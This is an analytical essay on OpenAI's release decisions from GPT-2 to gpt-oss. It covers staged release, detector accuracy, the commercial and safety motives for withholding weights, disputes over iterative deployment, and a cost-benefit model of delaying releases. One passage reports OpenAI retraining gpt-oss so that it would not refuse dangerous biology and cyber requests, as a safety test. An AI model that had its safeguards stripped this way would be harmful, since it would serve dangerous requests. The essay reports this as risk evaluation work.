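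OpenAI's results complicate this. Its best detector, with about 95 per cent accuracy on text from the full GPT-2, used RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text. RoBERTa did consistently better than a GPT-2 of similar capacity. To train such a detector, a researcher needs many samples of the generator's writing but not its weights, and OpenAI had published samples from all four models in May. Those samples mattered because, as OpenAI also found, detectors trained on a large model's output work well on a small model's, but not the other way round. Without the weights, though, outsiders could not retrain the model to see how an adversary might evade detection. This was a real loss, since Grover's detector missed most of the text when the Middlebury researchers tried it on their extremist versions of GPT-2.

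Even 95 per cent accuracy is of limited use when machine-written text is rare. Suppose a website has a million posts and one in a hundred is machine-written. A detector that classified 95 per cent of each kind correctly would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human-written ones, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, fewer than one in ten would be. OpenAI thought a working system would need between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent accuracy, and recommended combining detectors with human judgement and other clues, such as how fast an account posts.

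OpenAI could have reduced the harm to research by sharing the full model more widely. It formed only four partnerships, with universities that had to report every four weeks and submit papers for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher. Most AI researchers got each version when the general public did, and many resented this. A 2021 Stanford report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Outside auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published something unflattering.

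### Futile, or a partial success?

Critics who called the staged release futile had predicted that others would copy GPT-2 almost at once. A New York University professor told the press that one person with enough computing power could do it within a month or two. These critics were roughly right that others could copy the model, but wrong about how soon a good copy would be public. By August, more than five groups had reproduced GPT-2, but none had published a full-sized version. Shevlane calls the staged release "a partial success" for this reason, although some of those groups may have kept their models private for ordinary commercial reasons.

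The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who had seen OpenAI's announcement in draft, was more favourable. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), she credited the lab with influencing Hugging Face, AI21, Grover's makers and Leahy, whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold. She pointed out that no norm gets full compliance, so a few defections do not prove that one has failed. She answered the worry that companies would use safety as a pretext by arguing that they can publish what a system does and why they are withholding it, and let others criticise the reasons.

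The two verdicts relate to different fears among the AI-risk critics. Scott Alexander had worried that open results would help the most careless developer, so the critics' point about copying matters more to him. A norm that most people respect does little good if the most careless developer ignores it. The delay kept finished weights only from people without money or connections. Withholding weights also requires securing them. When Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

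The evidence of coordination is more relevant to Bostrom's fear that leading labs would be too closely matched for any of them to pause. There are few such labs, and large companies were among those that held back. In early 2020 Google and Microsoft also kept the weights of big new language models private, in Microsoft's case because of concerns about machine-written text, according to Cameron. Jack Clark told MIT Technology Review that a field hoping to build AGI would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

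But these companies delayed only publication, and none is known to have slowed its training because of GPT-2. NVIDIA kept its weights private that August, but it had already trained a model more than five times the size of OpenAI's and published the training code.

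## OpenAI's move away from open publication after GPT-2

After GPT-2, OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model for almost six years. It sold access to GPT-3 but kept the weights private, and with GPT-4 it also stopped explaining how it had built the model. In August 2025 it published the weights of two models called gpt-oss.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | gpt-oss (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
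| Paper | Detailed research paper | Report on test results and safety | Model card and safety paper |
| Method | Size, design and data sources described | Withheld | Size and design described, data and training only in outline |
| Weights | Withheld | Withheld | Published |
| Access | OpenAI's commercial interface | ChatGPT subscription and commercial interface | Free download |
| OpenAI's stated reason | Revenue, the cost of running the model, control of misuse | Competition and safety | Demand from developers, wider access, research |

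### Selling access instead of releasing weights

In May 2020 OpenAI's researchers published a long paper on GPT-3. They gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, described a design close to GPT-2's, and listed the main sources of its training data. The following month the lab announced a commercial interface to the model. A customer's program sends text to OpenAI's computers, which run the model and return a continuation. OpenAI keeps the weights, so it can charge for use, look for abuse and close accounts.

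OpenAI said that selling access to GPT-3 through an interface would help pay for its research and make it easier to respond to misuse, and that the model was too large and expensive for most outsiders to run. Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI then and now runs Anthropic, still makes the argument about misuse. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), he argues that developers who release weights can no longer revoke access or update their safeguards. Shevlane counts the GPT-3 interface, like the staged release, among the new ways of sharing research that people tried because they were worried about risk, though OpenAI openly wanted the revenue too.

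OpenAI's restrictions on users also drove some of them away. In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a 2021 LessWrong discussion, one commenter complained that the restrictions had destroyed trust in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used GPT-3. Its players had mostly moved to alternatives that used GPT-J, an open model that some ran on their own computers. GPT-J came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Connor Leahy had co-founded in 2020, a year after he decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2.

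OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a report that covered its test results and safety work. The report left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of such large models. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was then the more pressing reason, though he expected safety to become more important. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly.

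OpenAI still published some models in the same period, including Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches pictures with text. Its restrictions applied mainly to the large language models that became its core products.

### A partial return to open weights

The larger gpt-oss model, which anyone may run, modify or sell, has 117 billion parameters, about 78 times as many as GPT-2. It uses only 5.1 billion of them for each word or piece of a word, because it runs four of the 128 small networks in each layer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reported that the model nearly matched o4-mini, one of the company's commercial models, on tests of reasoning.

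OpenAI disclosed much less about how to make such a model. It described the data only as mostly English text with a focus on science, technology, coding and general knowledge, and the later stages of training as similar to o4-mini's. Such limited disclosure is normal for the field. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

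The release came with far more evidence about safety than OpenAI had offered for GPT-2. Anyone with the weights can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. To test this risk, OpenAI trained two versions of the larger model on specialised biology and cybersecurity data so that they would not refuse dangerous requests, then measured what they could do. Neither version reached the "high" capability level in OpenAI's safety framework. Three outside groups reviewed the method and recommended changes, many of which OpenAI adopted. According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, OpenAI had postponed the release indefinitely in July over security concerns.

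This comes much closer to the risk assessment that the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked for in 2019. It can't rule out that somebody will later find a better way to retrain the model, and OpenAI couldn't recall the weights then. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two more versions, which check whether messages break a website's rules.

OpenAI's position in 2026 was less clear. On 22 July Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning American policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. But an OpenAI spokesperson said that progress by Chinese labs was "not an argument against openness", and that open source was part of democratising access, within a national framework that the company did not describe. Five days later, Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) listed OpenAI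 among dozens of companies that had signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict such models. OpenAI can consistently warn about the most powerful open models and oppose limits on all of them, but these positions leave it free to choose what it releases. That November it offered its flagship models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its commercial interface, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

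### Why OpenAI became less open

In January 2016, Sutskever responded to Scott Alexander's essay in an email, writing that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The email is the best evidence that the critics persuaded OpenAI, but also that the lab had always planned to become less open, because it was only three weeks old at the time. If the critics did change its leaders' minds, they did so almost immediately, and the public didn't find out for years.

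When OpenAI quoted Sutskever's email in 2024 to answer Musk's lawsuit, it left out the end of a sentence, in which Sutskever gave recruitment as a reason to keep sharing for the time being. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* printed the missing words and concluded that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. Half a sentence from one founder is weak evidence for that conclusion, but it does show that Sutskever valued openness partly because it helped the lab.

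At the April 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told jurors that there was no record of anyone promising Musk that the lab would open-source everything (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This is consistent with the exceptions to openness that OpenAI's staff had reserved from the beginning, but reserving the right to withhold work doesn't mean they planned to use it. The early exceptions were mainly for dangerous results, and before the Charter OpenAI had promised not to keep information private for private benefit. It came close to breaking that promise in 2023, when it cited competition as a reason for withholding GPT-4's details.

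The commercial explanation starts in March 2019, a month after the GPT-2 announcement, when OpenAI announced a for-profit arm that could pay investors a limited return. A company that sells access to a model has an obvious reason not to give the model away. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, also pushed it to sell products, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers quoted at length in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). In their account, Microsoft approved a $2 billion investment but at first put in only $1 billion, hoping that the smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". By 2021, Microsoft had the right to sell products using any OpenAI model short of AGI. Musk's lawyers had a strong interest in making this look bad, but they drew on internal documents.

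OpenAI's own messages from 2022 are stronger evidence, because its leaders did not write them for the public. That year Stability AI was winning over developers with open models. On 1 October Altman emailed the board to propose that OpenAI release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, and do it before Stability did (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He wrote that this "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and makes it harder for new projects to find funding.

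Altman was therefore willing to publish the weights of a model as capable as those OpenAI had kept private since 2020. BLOOM, a public model of GPT-3's size, existed by then, so one more might have added little danger. But the reason Altman gave was the effect on rivals. If the plan had worked, it would have left fewer competitors, which is better according to Bostrom's argument, but it would have done so by spreading capability in the way Alexander had warned against.

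His colleagues were also thinking about competition. In texts that Heath quoted, Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a minor matter and not going far enough "to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, another senior executive, wanted to reach the growing community of developers, partly to keep OpenAI's lead and reduce competition. But she objected to rushing out a model in a couple of weeks just because Stability AI was about to release one. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss.

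Competition also explains the timing of that release better than a change in the danger. On 31 January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the industry with a strong open model, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing model weights. He added that not everyone at the company agreed, according to Willison (2025). He later said that without an OpenAI release the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman 'Worried' About China's AI Progress*. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, cited demand from startups and developers who wanted to customise models and keep control of their data, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Greg Brockman called the open models "complementary" to OpenAI's other products, Fortune (2025) reported.

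Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI of keeping GPT-4 secret for commercial rather than safety reasons, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had already given both reasons, so the dispute is about how much each one mattered. A federal jury sided with Altman in 2026, but this doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI's lawyers had also argued that Musk sued too late, as KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial recorded.

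No single explanation fits everything OpenAI did. Concern about misuse plausibly explains why OpenAI withheld GPT-2, since it had no product to protect at the time, and probably shaped the tests and the delay of gpt-oss. From 2020 on, commercial motives explain more of the details. OpenAI withheld what it could sell and what would help competitors, and released a strong model when rivals were already giving theirs away. A lab that had fully accepted Alexander's argument would have become more reluctant to publish weights as its models improved. The claim that OpenAI always planned to stop publishing openly is true only in the weak sense that its founders never promised to share everything forever.

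### How AI-risk writers judged the change

In 2020, after GPT-3 appeared, a participant on LessWrong asked whether OpenAI's work might unintentionally increase existential risk. One respondent, who had worked at MIRI, thought OpenAI had changed for the better in several ways. They thought "Open" no longer really fitted the lab, and were glad of this because OpenAI now aimed to spread the benefits of AI instead of access to it. They guessed that the share of technical staff working on risk was larger at OpenAI than at DeepMind but smaller than at MIRI, and they encouraged people who took safety seriously to consider working at OpenAI.

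This is a clear example of someone with the critics' concerns treating the loss of openness as progress. But the respondent declined to judge OpenAI's overall effect, because that depends on what one compares it with. If OpenAI hired fewer people to make AI more capable, for example, the people it didn't hire might do the same work elsewhere with more resources. The questioner was more worried about GPT-3's appeal, which keeping the weights private does nothing to reduce. The model might impress a young student so much that they went to work on making AI more powerful without thinking much about safety.

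Another sympathetic observer commented in *Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI*, a 2021 discussion on a forum for effective altruists. OpenAI's launch in 2015 had alarmed them, and when they heard of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant in 2017, they thought it was an April Fools' joke. They felt better once people they trusted joined the lab, including the safety researcher Paul Christiano. They also took OpenAI's decision not to publish some models as a sign that it was "backing away from their dangerous openness focus". When Christiano left, they became worried again about who was making the decisions, despite the change in publication.

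Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was far harsher. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had badly damaged humanity's chances of survival and ruined a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among people working on AI. He judged that nothing else its founders had done in their lives mattered by comparison. After ChatGPT came out, he said in remarks reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise that a conference on the risk of an AI disaster had led to OpenAI, "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". In his view, the problem had always been that nobody knew how to build AI safely, not that a secret elite might get it, so openness was exactly the wrong ideal.

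Yudkowsky objected both to OpenAI's openness and to its launch. A commenter in the 2021 forum discussion pointed out that becoming less open later could only address the first objection. If the launch split the people working on AI safety, that harm was already done and had little to do with OpenAI's aims in 2021. The commenter wasn't sure, however, that Yudkowsky was right about the harm.

These public verdicts may be milder than what people said in private. In the same discussion, someone who had left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019 wrote that insiders with a bad impression of OpenAI had conflicts of interest and felt constrained in what they could say publicly. The observer who distrusted the 2017 grant remembered Yudkowsky asking the person who wrote a critical open letter in 2015 not to circulate it further, and had concluded that people were trying to fix things behind the scenes. In the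 LessWrong discussion, some participants still thought that arguing about OpenAI in public would only start a culture war. Someone who had worked at OpenAI for over five years disagreed and wanted the conversation to be public.

### What rivals could learn without the weights

MIRI adopted a more complete form of secrecy in November 2018, when Nate Soares, who ran the institute, announced that its new research would be private by default. A result would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to publish it, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Soares worried that understanding AI better might also help people make it more powerful. He also wanted researchers to be able to pursue an idea without first deciding whether it was safe to share.

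MIRI had no product to sell, so its secrecy is difficult to explain commercially. The secrecy also meant that donors and other researchers could not easily check whether the private work was any good. The main difference from OpenAI's approach in 2020 was that MIRI withheld ideas, while OpenAI published the ideas behind its model and withheld the trained model itself.

Those ideas included the value of making models larger. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers had published scaling laws for language models, which showed that a model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) falls predictably as the model grows. When data and training time are not bottlenecks, the loss is roughly proportional to *N*^(−0.076), where *N* is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore cuts its loss by about 5 per cent, and going from GPT-2's size to GPT-3's cuts it by about 30 per cent.

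Even a gain of 5 per cent is useful, because a company can use the formula to estimate what a larger budget will buy before spending the money. GPT-3 then showed that a lower loss brought useful new abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples in the user's text. Rivals could act on this without OpenAI's weights or code. The GPT-4 report withheld almost everything about the method, but competitors could infer from it that scaling still worked, because OpenAI wrote that it had predicted some of the model's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power or less.

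One participant in the 2021 LessWrong discussion thought that making scaling laws and GPT technology public knowledge was among the most harmful things OpenAI had done, saying that it had attracted new developers and investment and left less time before AGI. They also thought OpenAI's early openness had created a lasting expectation that labs should publish everything, which would make it harder for a lab to be cautious later. They conceded that others would probably have made the same discoveries eventually, but thought OpenAI had made them happen sooner.

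Someone else suggested that the timing might have helped, because DeepMind had far more resources than OpenAI. If scaling up language models leads to AGI, and DeepMind had been the first to show it, there might have been less time between learning what AGI would look like and having it. This argument assumes that DeepMind would have discovered scaling later and then moved faster. Nobody can check that, but the argument is still a reason to doubt that an early warning is always harmful.

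A defender of openness argued that secrecy makes a race worse. A lab that doesn't know what its rivals have will be afraid to pause, while a lab that expects to catch up within weeks or months by reading their publications can take time to work on safety. The defender compared this to the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which relied on each side being able to inspect the other, and argued that such trust takes years to build. The critic of OpenAI replied that leading labs could share information with one another without publishing it to the world. The critic said that withholding GPT-3's weights from the public did not mean distrusting DeepMind, only that "there exists at least one person in the world you don't trust". This answer is persuasive about weights, but it requires an agreement among competitors, which selling access to GPT-3 did not create.

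Selling access also gave rivals a way to learn from the model. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to imitate them, without seeing the original weights. By July 2026 American officials were accusing Chinese labs of distilling American models. That month the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, and its makers offered it with open weights.

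## The dispute over whether the caution about GPT-2 was a mistake

In early March 2025, about five weeks after Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about releasing weights, the company gave a new explanation for withholding GPT-2's. *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of OpenAI's general approach, says the company used to think of AGI as a "discontinuous moment" when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers can learn little from today's systems because they are too unlike AGI. They can only practice for it by treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI wrote that it took this approach with GPT-2.

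OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, each system resembles the next, so a lab makes the next one safe by releasing the current one and studying what happens. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and has concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

After leaving OpenAI, Miles Brundage, who had co-written the 2019 announcement and later led the company's policy research, accused it of rewriting history (TechCrunch, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said that no part of the GPT-2 release depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. In his view, the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He also asked for evidence that the caution was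 disproportionate given what people knew at the time. He conceded that publishing everything at once would probably have been fine, but said this did not make it responsible in 2019.

"Disproportionate" was probably OpenAI's own word. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a version of the passage with the phrase "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". OpenAI seems to have changed "disproportionate" to "outsized" soon after publication, and to have added that such caution is where safety lessons come from. The new wording is less critical of the 2019 decision, because "disproportionate" means the caution was excessive, while "outsized" allows that it might have been a deliberate exercise.

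### What OpenAI's staff believed in 2019

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it said it was withholding the model because of possible misuse and the need for publication norms, and did not mention AGI. Better evidence for Brundage's side comes from an interview he gave that same day with Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, on the podcast of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours (*Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*). Brundage, one of the people responsible for withholding GPT-2, publicly rejected the belief that OpenAI later gave as the reason. He said that people made too much of the distinction between short-term and long-term AI risks, and blamed overconfident views in which AI does not matter much until it "suddenly is a huge deal". He said the evidence increasingly pointed to "a more sort of gradual world".

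Brundage could speak only for himself, however, and seven people signed the original announcement. One was Ilya Sutskever, who in 2016 had accepted much of Scott Alexander's essay about the dangers of a fast takeoff. OpenAI may therefore be right that some of its leaders once expected a sudden jump, but the claim that this expectation led them to withhold GPT-2 lacks support.

OpenAI is also right that its staff treated the decision partly as practice for more dangerous systems, as some of them told Shevlane. But practising does not require believing that AGI will arrive suddenly. If systems improve gradually, a habit formed with one should carry over more easily to the next. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter marking GPT-2's fifth anniversary, recalled that the staff who looked at the model also saw "all the successors to it that could be built by simply scaling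 it up". They had begun to measure how ability grew with size, and they were worried about where that growth would lead. Someone who expects smooth progress can be more cautious about a model than its own abilities justify.

It is also unclear what OpenAI means by "continuous". MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* called OpenAI's messages about the pace of AGI confusing and asked the company to be clearer about its beliefs. A model's test scores can rise smoothly while a safeguard works up to some level of ability and then fails. Mowshowitz thinks changes of this kind are the main danger ahead, and that several past models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, felt like jumps. If he is right, studying the current system may not be enough to make the next one safe.

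### Was the staged release already iterative deployment?

Brundage's claim that the GPT-2 release foreshadowed iterative deployment fits what OpenAI did from May 2019 better than what it did in February. OpenAI did not announce a staged release until May, when it said it wanted to give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects of each release. Those aims are close to the ones it gave for iterative deployment in 2025, which were to understand misuse, give society time to adapt and let people benefit from AI. Before publishing the second model, OpenAI considered how people were using the first, the demand for beneficial uses and the chance that others would soon publish something similar. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* set out its lessons that August.

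One important difference is that OpenAI cannot recall published weights. Mowshowitz defended the GPT-2 delay by arguing that iterative deployment lets a lab test a model while it can still turn it off, and he wrote that this was exactly what happened. That is not quite accurate, because each stage permanently released another set of weights, and OpenAI kept control only of the larger models it had not yet published. OpenAI gained the ability to cut off users only with GPT-3's commercial interface.

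In April 2026, Sam Altman gave a third version of the history in *Our principles*, the text that leaves out the Charter's promise to stop competing (Altman, 2026). He wrote that OpenAI had been nervous about releasing GPT-2's weights because it was unsure how they would affect society. He called this "a misplaced worry", but said it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out".

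Altman therefore agrees with Brundage that iterative deployment grew out of the GPT-2 release, although OpenAI had contrasted the two a year earlier. The company's accounts are compatible if the refusal in February reflected its old thinking and OpenAI learned the new approach from the staged release, but neither text makes that distinction.

Altman and Brundage also agree that GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless. Whether they disagree about OpenAI being right to worry depends on what Altman meant by "misplaced." If he meant only that the feared harm never came, Brundage had already agreed. If he meant that OpenAI should have known better, his own principles support OpenAI's caution. In the same text, he promised "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and relaxing limits as evidence comes in. OpenAI did not know in February 2019 how GPT-2 would affect society, and a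 lab following this rule would have acted much as OpenAI did.

### Clark's list of errors

Clark had helped to write the GPT-2 announcement and defend it in public. In 2024, by then at Anthropic, he reviewed its predictions one by one. He wrote that every malicious use on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with far better systems released much later, and with less serious effects than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use of language models had probably been one that OpenAI did not foresee, producing low-grade content to make money online.

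He attributed part of the error to the question he and his colleagues had asked, which was what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model. Few groups have a leading lab's skill and money. In his view, abuse became common only when companies gave the public very simple interfaces, such as ChatGPT. This complicates OpenAI's later preference for selling access over publishing weights, because an interface that helps the company police abuse also makes the model easy enough for an unskilled person to misuse.

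Clark also thought that OpenAI had offered too little evidence. For example, it had warned that people could use GPT-2 to impersonate others, but had run no experiment to test this. He did find its research comparing machine-written news with real articles helpful. His criticism does not rely on hindsight, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation had made much the same complaint in 2019, when OpenAI could have acted on it.

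His suspicion that the slow release backfired is harder to assess. He thought fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had published it immediately, because they would have been less eager to prove the lab wrong. Connor Leahy's attraction to the forbidden model supports this, although Hugging Face and Grover's developers adopted staged releases similar to OpenAI's. But the number of copies is a poor measure of how far the capability spread, because publishing GPT-2 in February would have made it available to everyone without any copying.

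Clark's last objection was that computing gets cheaper too fast for anyone to control a model like GPT-2. To be conservative, he doubled public estimates of its training cost, which gave $100,000 for 2019 and $500 for 2024. By January 2026, Andrej Karpathy could train a slightly better model for about $73, according to a post that Willison reproduced in *13 posts tagged “gpt-2”*. Karpathy calculated that the cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

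These figures are a strong argument against trying to withhold such a model permanently, but a much weaker one against a nine-month delay. At Karpathy's rate, the cost of training roughly halves in that time (a factor of 2.5^0.75). Donated computing and published code did more than falling prices to make the 2019 copies possible.

### Does a harmless outcome show that the delay was wrong?

Whether OpenAI should have delayed the full release of GPT-2 depends on what could reasonably be expected in February 2019. People who cite GPT-2 as a false alarm often overlook this when they reason that the delay was a mistake because no disaster followed the release. Let *p* be the probability that a reasonable person would then have given to serious harm from publishing the full model at once. Let *H* be the size of that harm, *f* the fraction of it that a delay would prevent, and *C* the damage the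 delay would do to research and to the lab's standing. If these are the only factors, the delay is worthwhile when *pfH* is greater than *C*.

The numbers below are purely illustrative. They set *H* at 100 units and *C* at 1.

| Chance of serious harm (*p*) | Fraction prevented (*f*) | Expected harm avoided | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 2.5 | Delay |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5 | Publish |
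| 5% | 10% | 0.5 | Publish |

If immediate publication has a 5 per cent chance of causing serious harm, and a delay would prevent half of that harm, the lab should wait. In the 95 per cent of cases where immediate publication would have done no serious harm, the lab will look overcautious afterwards, even though it made the right decision.

A harmless outcome is still some evidence of who judged the risk better. Suppose a sceptic had put the chance of harm at 1 per cent and the lab had put it at 5 per cent. Their probabilities for a harmless outcome were then 0.99 and 0.95, so the result shifts the odds in the sceptic's favour by a factor of only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. If someone had been 90 per cent sure of serious harm, the factor would be 9.9, and the result would count heavily against them. OpenAI, which admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, was making the weaker kind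 of claim, while some newspaper headlines were closer to the stronger kind.

GPT-2's release was an imperfect test of the model's danger, since the public had nine months of warning before the full model came out. But the weights have been available ever since, and Clark attributes most of the later abuse to better models, so it is reasonable to conclude that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous. That does not mean someone in February 2019 should have been certain of this.

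Critics of the delay have a better argument that doesn't rely on hindsight. OpenAI knew that some groups could train their own version, and the delay would hardly have affected a government or a large company. If those most likely to do serious harm were also best able to copy the model, then *f* was small, perhaps small enough to make publication the better choice even at a 5 per cent risk. The delay might also have done more harm than the table allows for, once we count the research that outsiders could not do and the resentment that Clark describes.

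The calculation also leaves out the value of what a lab learns by delaying. If that value is *V*, the delay is worthwhile when *pfH* + *V* is greater than *C*, so a large enough *V* would justify it even if the model posed no risk. Altman's account implies that *V* was very large, because he credits the GPT-2 worry with one of OpenAI's most important discoveries. He can consistently call the worry misplaced, but he would find it hard to call the delay a bad decision. *V* could also be negative overall, if the public learns from a false alarm to ignore the next warning.

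### Who has to prove what

Brundage cared about the history mainly because of what OpenAI might do next. He feared that the company was creating a burden of proof under which "concerns are alarmist" and people need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before they act. The calculation supports his view that this would be a poor rule. With *H* at 100, *C* at 1 and *f* at one half, a delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 2 per cent. A lab that delayed only when the chance reached 50 per cent would accept an expected loss of up to 25 units to avoid losing 1 unit by delaying.

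His reading fits the passage about GPT-2 better than it fits the rest of the document, most of which he praised. OpenAI also wrote that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize". It accepted that some future model might be too risky to release normally, and said it might test such a model in a secure setting or limit access to trusted users. But GPT-2 is the only model the document describes OpenAI withholding, and OpenAI presents that decision as an example of a way of thinking it has abandoned. A manager under pressure to ship a product could easily conclude that such caution is outdated.

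Several outsiders doubted how much OpenAI could learn from deployment. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases systems often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would be so alike. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warned that gradual releases could expose the public to harmful abilities before anyone had fixed them. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models, but only if labs use it partly "to figure out when to stop". He argues that when abilities are growing exponentially, a lab that waits until it can see the damage will act too late.

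A low burden of proof has its own dangers. If *H* is the extinction of humanity, even a minute probability can seem to justify any sacrifice, and Clark worried that people who expected AGI to destroy humanity had begun to reason this way. He had become wary of proposals such as licensing AI development, because governments rarely give back the power they receive. This objection is stronger against a law than against a company's own delay, such as OpenAI's, which ended after nine months. Clark preferred a few measures that would be useful in almost any future, including government monitoring of AI's abilities and effects, which OpenAI had recommended in the GPT-2 announcement.

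The argument resumed in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. On 8 April a user called surprisetalk posted Slate's 2019 article *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release* on the technology forum Hacker News. Some commenters thought both companies had used the same marketing trick, while another thought both had been right to pause. The comments are mostly anonymous and show only that people were making the comparison.

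One commenter objected that OpenAI's refusal to publish GPT-2's weights was not equivalent to what Anthropic did with Mythos. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because in February 2019 OpenAI gave the general public no other way to use the full model. The difference matters more when the restriction is lifted. Anthropic can admit more users to a model on its own computers and shut them out again if something goes wrong, whereas OpenAI could not take back GPT-2's weights once it had published them. That made waiting more valuable for GPT-2 than for a hosted model of equal danger. But Mythos had already found security flaws that made it the more dangerous of the two.

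GPT-2's harmlessness is therefore poor evidence about the risk from Mythos. It could still be a reason to distrust warnings from AI labs in general, some of which involve the same people. Testing this would require a long list of such warnings, each with the probability of harm the lab assigned in advance. The probabilities matter because a lab that delays a release over a 5 per cent risk of harm should usually turn out to have delayed unnecessarily. OpenAI gave no probability in its 2019 announcement.

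## The promise to stop competing, tested from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a rival project and start assisting it included a probability, unlike its warning about GPT-2. As an example of a trigger, OpenAI gave a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. The brief reactions of 2018 did not mention that figure. From 2022 on, as language models improved, people began to ask what the pledge would require of OpenAI, and when.

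### Stopping late after racing early

In a 2022 LessWrong post about common misconceptions, Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI, quoted the pledge to rebut the idea that the lab was unaware of race dynamics. The pledge does show awareness, but it does not show that OpenAI acted on what it knew. One reader complained that the post mostly refuted cruder claims than the ones critics were making.

Another commenter thought that worrying about a race and then stopping at the last minute "seems a lot better than nothing", but could not see why the same worry had so little effect on the rest of OpenAI's conduct. Researchers need time before AGI to learn how to control it, and the commenter would much rather have had twenty years than ten. They thought OpenAI had used up some of that time by releasing GPT-3, which showed every other developer that large language models worked.

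The commenter also doubted that OpenAI could tell when a rival had passed 50 per cent. They suggested the pledge should apply as soon as OpenAI would otherwise decide to race, since a lab can at least know its own plans. But companies rarely make one clear decision to race. In October of that year Altman proposed releasing an open model before Stability AI could, partly to discourage competitors. That looks like racing, although Stability AI was not close to AGI and OpenAI had no particular reason to assist it.

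Hilton thought the disagreement was largely about facts. He wrote that OpenAI's leaders expected a slower takeoff than their critics did, were more hopeful about making AI safe, and worried more about malicious developers. A former employee recalled another argument from the lab's early days, the risk of a "hardware overhang". If AI research goes slowly while chips keep improving, developers who reach AGI may suddenly be able to run it on far more hardware. In hindsight, the former employee thought this effect was real, but also thought OpenAI had sped up AI without adequately considering the downsides.

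Scott Alexander, who had attacked OpenAI's openness in 2015, made similar arguments in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), his response to the company's statement of its plans. He asked readers to imagine that ExxonMobil promised to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat, and kept selling oil until then. An environmentalist might be touched by the promise but still wonder whether climate change was already a real threat, and whether the company would ever admit that it was.

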